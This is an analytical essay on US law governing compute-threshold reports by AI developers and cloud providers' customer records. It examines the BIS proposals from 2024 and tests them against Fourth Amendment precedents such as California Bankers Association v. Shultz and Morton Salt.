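# Threshold reports and cloud customer records: how US law limits government access to each

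## The two designs and the law that applies to them

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the amount of computation those chips perform is one of the few facts about AI development that an outsider can measure. Governments have therefore looked to computation to learn who is building the most powerful systems. In the United States, a rule of this kind could take two main forms. The first is a threshold report, which a law requires once a training run passes a stated amount of computation. The second is standing customer records, which are the identity, payment and usage records that a cloud provider keeps on all its customers, whether or not anyone has asked for them, and that officials can seek later. Each design must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches, and with a handful of statutes on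 who may disclose or read the information.

### Training runs, thresholds and rented machines

An AI model learns from data during a training run. The developer (the company or person that trains the model) starts with a large set of numbers called weights, feeds in data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights, and repeats this for weeks or months. A run's size is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty begins, and American rules repeatedly use 10²⁶.

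A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand such chips running at their rated speed would take 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days. At 40 per cent of that speed, which is closer to what large runs achieve, they would take about a month.

Few organisations own that many chips. Many developers rent them from a cloud provider, which owns the hardware while the customer controls the software that runs on it. The provider's billing and scheduling records show which account rented how many chips, of what kind, and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and the rental time gives a ceiling on the number of operations. That ceiling doesn't show what the customer used the chips for, since training a new model and answering users'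 queries with an existing one can take the same number of chips for the same length of time.

In *Compute Monitoring*, a law review Note on the constitutional problems of such rules, Lu (2025) gives the usual reasons for regulating through computation: it is measurable, a few suppliers control most of it, and large models require it. US officials have given additional reasons, which differ between the two rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, wanted reports from developers so that it could judge whether their models were reliable, whether they could withstand cyberattacks, and how far foreign adversaries might misuse them. The case for customer records began with foreign hackers who rent American servers to carry out attacks. The White House argued in 2021 that investigators needed to obtain information through legal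 process before these hackers switched servers and destroyed the evidence.

A count of operations is only a proxy for any of this, because two training runs of equal size can produce a dangerous model and a harmless one. Lu points out that a government trying to tell them apart may press providers for data well beyond usage totals. Much of the legal difficulty comes from demands for that additional data.

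### Who must speak, about whom, and who keeps the record

A company must send a threshold report to the government on a date set by law, even if no official suspects it of anything. Each report covers one event or plan, and the government keeps a copy. Only a handful of companies have to file. Standing customer records cover every account with a cloud provider, though nearly all of those accounts will never train anything large. The provider collects the same few facts about each account and stores them on its own systems, and officials see a particular record only when they demand it.

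Actual rules mix these features, so it helps to ask of every provision who must speak, about whom, and who keeps the record.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the clearest example of a requirement that developers report on themselves. In section 4.2(a), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this authority on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It proposed a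 permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024).

The September proposal would have worked in two stages. In the first, a US person conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline (April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15). The same rule would have covered anyone acquiring, or planning to acquire, a cluster networked at more than 300 gigabits a second and theoretically capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting them as one. The executive order had set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

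That first email could be very short. The developer's heavier duty would be to answer the questions BIS sent in reply, within 30 calendar days. Those questions would have to cover at least training activities and the security around them, who owned and possessed the model's weights, the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and any other information about safety, reliability or national security risk. BIS could also ask about other topics. The developer would have to correct an incomplete filing within 14 days and answer clarifying questions within seven days. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

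BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above either threshold, and that the total burden on new respondents would be 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 filed, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which is modest for companies that can afford such clusters. However, the estimate dates from 2024, and more companies cross a fixed threshold as training runs grow.

The January 2024 proposal is harder to classify, because BIS put both designs into one rule. Its title is that of the executive order behind it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service", the regulatory term for rented computing. Each provider would maintain a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer it would have to collect:

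- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 per cent
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet
- an email address and a telephone contact
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

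The provider would then verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. BIS left out the national identification number, which was on the original executive order's list of records (Federal Register, 2021), after concluding from public comments that verifying such numbers would be burdensome and unnecessary.

The proposed customer identification rules would not have applied to an account if the customer and every beneficial owner were US persons. But a provider cannot know that without asking, so an American developer would still have had to identify itself well enough for the provider to tell that it was exempt. BIS's preamble described the minimum data collection as covering all prospective customers, though the text of the rule requires the full list of data only from foreign ones. Even on the broader reading,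 the two-year retention duty covered only foreign customers, so the proposal was narrower than standing customer records in the full sense, which cover every customer.

BIS could demand a copy of the provider's written programme within ten calendar days, and could request an audit of its procedures. Providers would also send annual certifications, with some detail on foreign accounts they had failed to verify. The proposed text contains no general duty to hand over an individual customer's file on request. In the preamble, BIS said that unidentified customers frustrate "compulsory legal process", which suggests it expected investigators to use a subpoena or court order.

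The other half of the January proposal would require providers to report on AI training by their customers. A provider would have to file a report with BIS within 15 calendar days of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks and similar abuse, or within 15 days of learning about such a transaction. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would repeat the identity and payment details and add the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the model of chip. It would also have to describe how the trained weights were protected and any security breach in the last four years that had exposed weights or source code.

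Those last items presumably concern the customer's own practices and go beyond what a provider learns from renting out machines. Its billing system does not show whether someone stole a model from the customer three years ago, so to complete the form, the provider would have to ask the customer.

The January proposal also set no numerical threshold. BIS intended to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules, and said only that they might include computation above a specified quantity. Lu objects that the draft required providers to flag models by capability without saying how to determine it, so that compliance would draw in model inputs, metadata or training data. Whether it would have done so depends on the interpretive rules, which BIS never wrote. If BIS had chosen a simple operation count, a provider could have answered largely from usage records. Still, one of BIS's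 own examples supports her. In it, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, then gains "new insights about the model's capabilities" during training, and the transaction becomes reportable. "Knowledge" in the proposal also included awareness of a high probability, which BIS would infer if a provider wilfully avoided the facts.

| Provision | Who must speak | About whom | What triggers the duty | Who keeps the record |
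|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, training runs | Developer | Itself | A run above 10²⁶ operations, current or planned within six months | BIS |
| September 2024, clusters | Owner or acquirer, which may be a cloud provider | Itself | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking | BIS |
| January 2024, customer identification | Customer, to the cloud provider | Foreign customer and its owners | Opening an account | Cloud provider |
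| January 2024, training reports | Cloud provider | Foreign customer | Knowledge of a covered training transaction; no figure set | BIS |

### What is in force

Neither federal proposal seems to have become a final rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI laws, listed the September proposal as not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. Lu still called the January proposal a draft in the fall of 2025.

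By then both had lost support. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and days later ordered an immediate review of all agency actions taken under it, including regulations (Federal Register, 2025). The September proposal rested on that order and the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the President gather information about industries important to national defence. Revoking the order did not repeal the statute, but Congress renews most of the statute's powers for limited terms, so anyone who hopes to revive the developer reports under it should first check that those powers are current.

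The customer identification half of the January proposal has a firmer legal basis. It came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term. The Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) shows that he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a declared national emergency. A notice of March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) continues the emergency over foreign cyberattacks and lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken to address it. The notice also records that Executive Order 14110 has been revoked. Executive Order 13984 therefore remains in force, but it directs the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, and cloud providers do not have to run an identification programme under it until a regulation is final. The training reports came from Executive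 Order 14110 and would need a new source of authority.

The current administration's approach to frontier models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their cyber abilities, not on a computation threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not address mandatory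 reporting, so it neither creates a threshold report nor rules one out.

States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send it periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. These are not threshold reports in the strict sense, because developers file them in response to an incident or an assessment. Passing 10²⁶ operations brings a developer under the law but does not by itself require a notice.

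### The Fourth Amendment's vocabulary

The Fourth Amendment protects the right of the people "to be secure in their persons, houses, papers ...". It allows a warrant only if it is based on probable cause supported by an oath and specifically describes the place to search and the persons or things to seize.

A search, in this sense, is a government act that the Fourth Amendment regulates, and not every act of looking is one. Courts find a search where officials physically intrude on a person's property to gather information. More often, they ask whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. That phrase comes from Justice Harlan's opinion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. Under this test, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation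 as reasonable. If either requirement is not met, the government may look without satisfying the Amendment, although a statute may still restrict it.

A warrant is a judge's advance permission to search. To get one, an officer must show probable cause, which means a fair probability, based on stated facts, that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A subpoena is an order to produce documents or to testify. The recipient, rather than an officer, goes through the files and gathers the documents, and can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the order before complying. Partly for that reason, courts do not require probable cause for a subpoena. They ask, roughly, whether the material is relevant to a lawful inquiry and whether the demand is reasonable in scope.

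An administrative subpoena is a subpoena that an agency issues itself, under a statute, without first going to a judge. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce the demand. This gives the recipient precompliance review, which is a chance to have a neutral decision-maker examine the demand before any punishment for refusing it. Lawyers use "legal process" as the collective term for subpoenas, court orders and warrants. The Defense Production Act authorises the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the same provision covers reports, record-keeping and inspections. A single grant of power can thus support either design, but the constitutional limits on each differ.

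### Compelling, looking and objecting

Arguments about compute reporting often conflate three questions: whether the government may compel the information at all, what it must show each time it later looks at that information, and who may object. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a bank must keep records of its customers' cheques, but that requirement alone does not determine whether a detective needs a warrant to read them.

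Whether the government can compel reporting is a question about the rule as a whole, and a court can decide it before anyone has filed anything. The nearest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made banks keep records and report certain transactions. That case and the other leading ones concern banking and telephones, not cloud providers or training runs, so applying them to compute means arguing by analogy, and a court could reject the analogy.

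The two designs differ more sharply in how they govern later access to the information. Once a developer has filed a threshold report, the government holds it, and officials can consult it again without another search of the developer. The limits on those officials are mainly statutory. In the September 2024 proposal, for example, BIS promised to treat responses as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars disclosure unless the President finds that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. Standing customer records stay with the provider, so officials need authority for each demand. How much they must show depends on the kind of record. The constitutional arguments come from *Miller*, which concerned bank records, and from *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, which both concerned phone location data. The Stored Communications Act may require more than the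 Constitution does.

A person ordinarily cannot object that officials violated someone else's Fourth Amendment rights. A developer that must report on its own training run receives the demand and can contest it. When a cloud provider has to report instead, it can object to the burden on its own business, but the customer has more at stake and may never learn of the demand. The customer also faces the third-party doctrine, under which a person generally keeps no Fourth Amendment right in information voluntarily given to someone else.

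The January 2024 proposal would have drawn even fewer objections because it dealt with foreign customers. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he lacked a sufficient voluntary connection to the United States. It is an open question whether renting servers in Virginia creates such a connection, and a company that does nothing else in the country would have difficulty arguing that it does. A drafter who extends the same duties to American customers loses that advantage and must defend the rule against people who can clearly invoke the Amendment.

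## Testing a compelled report

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the Supreme Court upheld a duty to keep records and a duty to send reports, but for different reasons and with different reservations. Anyone citing the case to support a compute rule needs to know which of those reasons also apply to compute.

### One statute, two duties

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to reduce financial secrecy. Some larger banks had stopped photocopying cheques, which left investigators without records to follow, and Americans were using secret foreign accounts to evade tax and hide the proceeds of crime. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it, the Act let the Secretary of the Treasury require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". Penalties applied only to someone who broke a regulation issued under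 the Act, so the Secretary's regulations largely determined what could be punished.

The Treasury Secretary's record-keeping regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act required each bank to record the name and taxpayer identification number of anyone who opened an account, and to copy cheques drawn on it for more than $100. The first version covered cheques of any size, but a Treasury task force found that exempting small ones would do little harm to investigations. An official estimated that these made up 90 per cent of personal cheques. Banks also had to document most loans above $5,000 and instructions to send more than $10,000 abroad. They had to keep most of these records for five years. The records stayed with the bank, and investigators who wanted them had to use the same legal process as before the Act.

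The other half of the Act required reports to the government without any request. A bank had to tell the Internal Revenue Service about each cash transaction above $10,000. Its report gave the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person making the transaction, the same facts about anyone that person was acting for, the amount and type of currency, and a summary of the transaction. The bank did not have to report such transactions by established customers whose large cash dealings were normal for their business. Individuals also had to report moving more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border, and to disclose any foreign bank account on their tax returns.

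A developer that files a threshold report is reporting on itself, like a traveller who declares his own cash, whereas a cloud provider that reports on a customer is more like a bank that reports on its customers.

### Judging the regulation, not the statute

Several bank customers, a bank, the state bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in June 1972. Sweigert, writing for a three-judge district court in its *Memorandum of Decision*, upheld the record-keeping and the foreign reports but blocked the domestic cash reports. He objected to how much the Act would let a Treasury Secretary demand. The regulation required only banks to report, and only cash transactions over $10,000. The Act would have allowed the Secretary to require reports from customers as well as banks, on cheques as well as cash, in any amount. Since banks already had to copy cheques, a later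 Secretary could have made them report the name of everyone a customer paid.

Sweigert accepted that customers generally could not block a subpoena for their bank's records. But in the cases that established this, the agency had asked only for the bank's own records, had used a summons or subpoena, and had a specific inquiry under way. Routine reports under the Act had none of these features, and neither the bank nor the customer could have a judge review the demand beforehand. He also doubted that collecting so many records would help. A Treasury official had told Congress that only a small percentage of the 20 billion cheques Americans wrote each year would be useful to an investigation.

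The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, thought the lower court should have considered the reporting the Secretary had actually required, not what he might have required, because nobody could be penalized until a regulation existed. The plaintiffs pointed to a clause that had let the Secretary impose further duties by written order. The Treasury had deleted the clause during the lawsuit, but Rehnquist wrote that it would have made no difference even if it had stayed, since the Secretary had never used it to demand the banks' records.

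By analogy, the breadth of the Defense Production Act should not by itself invalidate a narrow compute report written under it. Under the same reasoning, developers would have to wait to bring some challenges. In its September 2024 proposal, BIS reserved the right to ask developers about topics beyond those it listed. If a developer challenged this clause before receiving any questions, a court would probably find the claim premature. Once BIS sent a questionnaire, a court would judge the questions in it.

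### Records that stay where they are

The banks argued that Congress was really targeting their customers, and that it was unreasonable to make banks do the paperwork for surveillance. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress could sensibly choose the bank as record-keeper, because a bank is a party to every cheque drawn on it, takes on obligations when it pays one, and profits from the general acceptance of cheques. The Court added that Congress could require records without regulating the underlying conduct. This matters for compute because no federal statute yet governs model training. The cost did not trouble the justices. The only figures before them showed that Bank of America had spent $392,000 on copying in 1971, about 0.2 per cent of its net income of more than $178 million.

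The banks in the case had federal deposit insurance, so the Court treated the record-keeping as a condition of receiving public money and declined to consider what would follow if Congress had relied only on its power over interstate commerce. Cloud providers have no such insurance. I don't expect this difference to invalidate a customer-records rule, because courts have upheld many other business record-keeping requirements under the commerce power, but a provider's lawyer would certainly raise it.

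The customers argued that a bank copying cheques under compulsion acts for the government, so the copying is itself a seizure. The Court agreed that the banks were compelled, but not that they acted for the government or that the copying was a seizure. The records concerned the banks' own dealings, and many banks had already kept them voluntarily. Most importantly, the regulations gave officials no access beyond existing legal process. A customer who objected to disclosure would have to wait until an investigator served a summons or subpoena. The Court applied the same reasoning to the ACLU, which feared that copies of deposited cheques would amount to a list of its donors.

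A rule on standing customer records can rely on this holding only if it limits government access in the same way. If BIS could log in to a provider's billing system at any time, the arrangement would be closer to continuous reporting, and the rule would have to pass the test for reports.

### Reports people file about themselves

The U.S. Supreme Court readily upheld the foreign reporting requirements. Rehnquist reasoned that a duty to report cannot in itself violate the Fourth Amendment, because otherwise income tax returns would be unconstitutional, and in 1911 the Court had upheld even the publication of corporate tax returns. He gave great weight to the transactions' crossing a national border, where officials may already examine travellers and their belongings. The regulations also targeted the transactions most open to abuse and exempted small sums.

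The plaintiffs also argued that the reports violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects a person from compelled self-incrimination. The Court held that this argument came too early. Someone required to file a return must still file it, but can object to a particular question and have a court rule on the objection. Companies cannot object on this ground because they have no privilege against self-incrimination.

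### Morton Salt and the privacy of companies

The domestic cash reports involved no border crossing, so the justices turned instead to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a court of appeals had enforced the order. The companies filed reports on their compliance. More than four years later, in September 1947, the FTC gave them 30 days to file new reports with a complete statement of prices and terms of sale, and price lists going back to January 1944. It had no evidence that any of them had resumed the banned practices. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, and the government sued them for $100 a day each.

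Justice Jackson ruled for the FTC even assuming, as the companies complained, that it was on a fishing expedition. A court may call for evidence only in a case before it, but an agency that enforces a law can act more like a grand jury and investigate on suspicion, or simply to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Its demand is valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

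Jackson also wrote that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy", because they hold their legal existence as a privilege, affect the public collectively, and trade across state lines by federal permission. He found it unnecessary to decide whether the Fourth Amendment covers corporations, but he said they should have protection from unlawful demands. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), the Court held that tax agents had violated the Amendment by entering a company's office without a warrant. A company therefore has a much weaker claim against an order to write and submit a report than against a warrantless entry into its office.

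In *Morton Salt*, the U.S. Supreme Court set two limits that bear on compute. One of the salt companies had warned that, if the FTC won, it could order car makers to submit cars as part of their reports. Justice Jackson replied that the power to demand reports stops well short of that. He also expected a company that finds a demand excessive to ask the agency to narrow it before going to court. Neither salt company had done so, and both had denied that the FTC could demand any report.

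In *California Bankers*, the Court applied the *Morton Salt* test to banks that had done nothing wrong. That weakens the argument that a developer training a large model should be treated differently because, unlike the salt producers, it is not already under an order to change its conduct.

### What the cash reports settled

In considering the banks' own rights, the U.S. Supreme Court again relied on the fact that the bank was a party to each transaction and earned money from it. Rehnquist conceded that the form included some information only because the government wanted it, so the regulation made the bank question its customer. He accepted this because the extra information was "sufficiently described and limited in nature" and had enough connection to a "tenable congressional determination" that criminals misused such transactions. The rule also covered only abnormally large cash transactions.

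In *California Bankers*, the Court did not rule on the customers' own Fourth Amendment rights. None of them had claimed to have made, or to be about to make, a cash transaction above $10,000, so none could show that a bank would report on them. The Court added in a footnote that it did not mean to imply that a customer who could show this would win. It also left open whether customers must receive notice of a report. The case therefore supports the government's power to make a bank report, but it does not hold that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim. That argument has to come from *Miller*, decided two years later.

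### Powell's reservation and the dissents

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, signed the majority opinion but wrote separately. He accepted reports of large cash transactions, but said a significant extension of the reporting requirement would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because financial dealings can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and because officials received the reports without a judge's review. The majority opinion binds lower courts in full, but without these two justices it would have had only four votes. Powell was concerned with individuals' private lives, and a count of the operations in a company's training run reveals little about anyone's beliefs. The concern is greater if a report names the company's researchers or describes what they are training the model to do.

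Douglas (1974), dissenting in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz*, started from the same observation and went much further. He wrote that a person "is defined by the checks he writes", and that an official who reads them learns about his doctors, creditors, religion and politics. He thought the government needed probable cause to receive such information. He also argued that earlier record-keeping laws had monitored the record-keeper or its business, whereas this one made banks spy on their customers. A developer's report on its own run would fit within the older tradition as he described it, but a provider's report on a customer would not.

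Justice Brennan objected that Congress had delegated power over matters touching fundamental rights to the Secretary in vague terms, with criminal penalties attached. In his view, the Secretary could not cure the statute by issuing a restrained regulation. The district court had taken a similar approach, which the majority rejected.

Justice Marshall objected to separating the keeping of records from the reading of them. He argued that the seizure took place when the government forced the bank to make the copy. He called the majority's reasoning a "hollow charade" because customers who sued before a demand were too early, and once the bank held the copies they would have no standing to object. He had evidence that legal process did little to limit access in practice, since a Justice Department official had told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI saw bank records without it "with some degree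 of frequency". Marshall lost, but his point is a practical warning for standing customer records. The majority's holding assumes that officials will use legal process, and a rule that doesn't address voluntary disclosure by providers does nothing to ensure that they will.

### A checklist for reports

Neither case sets out a list, and a court would ask in the end whether the demand is unreasonable. The two opinions can still be turned into seven questions for a drafter:

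1. Does a statute authorise this agency to demand this report, and what do the regulation and the form actually require?
2. Can the company tell from the text when it must file and what it must write?
3. Is each item reasonably relevant to a purpose that the agency may pursue, preferably one that Congress has identified?
4. Is the reporting company a party to the event, and does it already hold the facts or collect them for its own use?
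5. If it has to get a fact from someone else, is that fact specific and limited?
6. Does the report describe a company's business, or does it reach into an individual's private life?
7. Can the company ask the agency to narrow the demand, and get to a court before penalties become ruinous?

The first three questions and the last come from *Morton Salt*. The fourth and fifth come from the cash-report holding, and the sixth combines Jackson's remarks on corporations with Powell's reservation. A poor answer to one question does not necessarily invalidate a reporting requirement. All seven apply to computation only by analogy.

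### A developer reporting its own run

The easiest filing to test is the September 2024 proposal's short notice of current and planned runs. Developers would argue that the government lacks authority to require it because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act in 1950, without AI in mind. The salt companies made a similar argument about the FTC's novel use of its power, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. The Court has since become more suspicious of agencies that find large new powers in old statutes, notably in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A reporting duty is modest compared with the emissions rule in that case, but basing the duty on a new statute would be safer.

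A new statute would also help the government show that the reports are relevant. Before Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, it heard extensive testimony about how criminals used banks, and the justices deferred to Congress's conclusions. The Defense Production Act contains no comparable finding about training runs, so BIS would have had to rely largely on the President's judgment and its own.

The notice does well on the remaining questions. Its trigger is a number, and BIS specified how to count. Plans are less definite than completed runs, but a company that has reserved a hundred thousand chips for the spring knows that it is planning a run. The developer reports on its own conduct, and it measures its computation because computation costs it money. Anyone able to pay for 10²⁶ operations is almost certainly a company, and companies have only a limited claim to privacy.

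BIS's follow-up questions are harder to assess in advance. If BIS asks who owns the model's weights or what the developer's red-team tests found, the developer has the facts to answer. A question about "any other" safety or national security risk is much less definite, and a developer could reasonably ask BIS what it means. *Morton Salt* suggests that the developer should do so in writing before refusing to answer. The 30 days allowed for a response is the same period the FTC gave the salt producers.

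A demand can also go beyond a report. If BIS ordered a developer to submit the weights themselves, the developer could argue that it was being made to hand over its product rather than report on it. An order to run new dangerous-capability tests and send in the results is less clear. The FTC asked companies for an account of what they were already doing, and the cash reports required banks to ask customers a few questions. Neither precedent covers a duty to run weeks of experiments to produce the information reported. A drafter who wants such tests should seek express authority for them rather than include them in a reporting requirement.

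### A cloud provider reporting a customer's run

A provider's report can closely resemble the bank's cash report if it covers only what the provider sells. Suppose a rule required a report on any customer whose rented chips could perform more than 10²⁶ operations over the rental period. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider can calculate this from the invoice, just as a teller can count banknotes. It is also a party to the rental and profits from it. The rule would cover some customers who trained no models and used the chips to answer users' queries, but the cash reports also covered many honest deposits, and the Court did not object.

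The bank was a party to the cash transaction it reported, whereas a cloud provider is a party only to the rental of the machines on which the customer later carries out the training run. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that a bank knows nothing of the background to a cheque, and the cash form required little more than the parties, the money and a summary of the transaction. A provider could argue that a rental report is equivalent to the cash form, but that a training report would require it to disclose the background.

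The January 2024 proposal asked for the background because the duty to report depended on what the customer's model might be able to do. Two customers who rented the same 20,000 chips for the same 60 days would have identical invoices, even if one trained a model to forecast the weather and the other trained a model to find flaws in software. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know the training data, the model's design and the results of tests that the customer may not yet have run. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

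This raises problems under the second, fourth and fifth questions together. The provider cannot tell when it must file, does not hold the facts, and would have to obtain an open-ended range of information. BIS could reply that banks exercised judgment too. Under the Treasury's rules before 1970, banks reported cash transactions that they judged to exceed what was normal for the customer's business. The regulations that the Court upheld kept a similar judgment in the exemption for established customers. But a bank could judge a shop's normal takings from the shop's own deposits. When in doubt, it could file, and the government would learn about one more large deposit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Congress also intended the Act to allow more definite standards than the old rules for what counted as unusual.

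A provider unsure of a model's capabilities has worse options. It could report every large customer, but then the capability test would no longer limit the rule, which would work as if BIS had set a numerical threshold. Or it could inspect the customer's work to check the model's capabilities. The proposal's broad definition of knowledge encourages inspection, and a provider that searches a customer's files because the government made it do so may count as a government agent.

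Customers would also be in a stronger position to sue than the depositors were. A developer planning a run above the threshold could say so in its complaint and name the provider that would have to report it, and it would then get the ruling that the depositors did not get. As a company, it would still have to overcome *Morton Salt*, and its best argument would probably concern the confidential detail in the report, such as the design of its model, rather than the fact that it had rented many chips. A foreign customer would have a harder case, because its claim to Fourth Amendment protection is doubtful and because the Court in *California Bankers* was most deferential about transactions that crossed the border.

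The drafter can avoid most of these problems by dividing the questions between the provider and the developer. The provider would report the account, the chips and the hours above a fixed figure. If BIS also wanted to know whether the customer was training a model, and how large a run it planned, the provider could ask the customer and pass on the answers without vouching for them, much as a bank asked the person at the counter whom he was acting for. BIS would ask the developer about any dangerous capabilities, since the developer has the model and can test it.

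## Testing how low a threshold may go

A rule that makes cloud providers report every customer above a threshold must set that threshold, but *California Bankers* approved only one, $10,000 in cash, and Justice Powell warned against going much further. The federal government has since extended reporting in three ways. The Treasury lowered the threshold to $200 in parts of the Mexican border region. Congress made companies report their owners, with no transaction threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, had the industry build a database of every trade. All three have been litigated, but few of the cases were decided on Fourth Amendment grounds.

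### Cash reports from $200

In 1988 Congress let the Treasury set reporting thresholds below $10,000, after complaints that money launderers were keeping their transactions under that amount. If the Secretary finds reasonable grounds to think extra reports are necessary, he may order businesses in a given area to report transactions above any amount he chooses, for up to 180 days at a time. Judge Koh traced the history of this power in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Treasury had expected to send its orders confidentially to particular institutions, usually by registered mail. In 1991 it required a single money transmitter in Houston to report transactions above $100, after an informant uncovered evidence of wrongdoing and tax agents searched the firm.

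The order of March 2025 was much broader. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects cash reports, applied it to every money services business in 30 ZIP codes near the border, across five counties in Texas and two in California. More than a million people live in those ZIP codes. These businesses cash cheques, change currency, sell money orders and send money abroad, often for people who do not use banks. They had to report each cash transaction above $200, while banks on the same streets and competitors in neighbouring ZIP codes did not. FinCEN hoped to catch drug cartels that split their money into small sums, and chose $200 to exclude only trivial amounts.

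FinCEN does not seem to have published a forecast of the number of reports, so the best figures come from the businesses. Five of those that sued in Texas expected their combined filings to rise from about 60 a month to almost 20,000, and one of the five expected its own to rise from five a month to 6,000. FinCEN estimates that a shop without automated filing needs about 24 minutes for each report. At that rate, 6,000 reports take 2,400 hours, roughly a month's work for fifteen full-time employees. Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego shop that usually has one person on duty, had never filed a cash report because it had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. The new order covered at least 99 per cent of its transactions.

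### The ruling in San Antonio

A Texas trade association and several businesses won the first full constitutional ruling. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Fred Biery barred the government from enforcing the reporting order against them while the case continued. A preliminary injunction requires plaintiffs to show, among other things, that they will probably win, and he found that they probably would on both the Fourth Amendment and agency procedure.

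The government had argued that *California Bankers* settled the Fourth Amendment question. Judge Biery disagreed, first because the $10,000 rule applied uniformly across the country and this order singled out certain businesses. He also pointed out that the older rule touched few of a bank's transactions, whereas a $200 threshold took in most of what these shops did. That made the order look to him like the "sweeping" demand that the Court had said in *Morton Salt* would exceed an agency's powers. He counted the paperwork against the order as well. (His opinion puts a thousand reports at 40 hours. At 24 minutes each, the correct figure is 400, which helps his argument.)

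As for the customers, the government relied on *Miller*, the 1976 decision on bank records. Judge Biery responded by citing *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to extend *Miller* to phone location data. He declined, at least at this early stage, to extend the approval of $10,000 reports to everyday $200 transactions.

His point about the share of transactions is the strongest, because the Supreme Court had relied on the cash transactions being abnormally large. His point about uniformity is weaker, because in *Morton Salt* the Court upheld a demand on named companies, although those companies were already under an order. He didn't say whether any one of his reasons would have been enough alone, so a drafter can't tell from the ruling where between $200 and $10,000 the constitutional problem begins.

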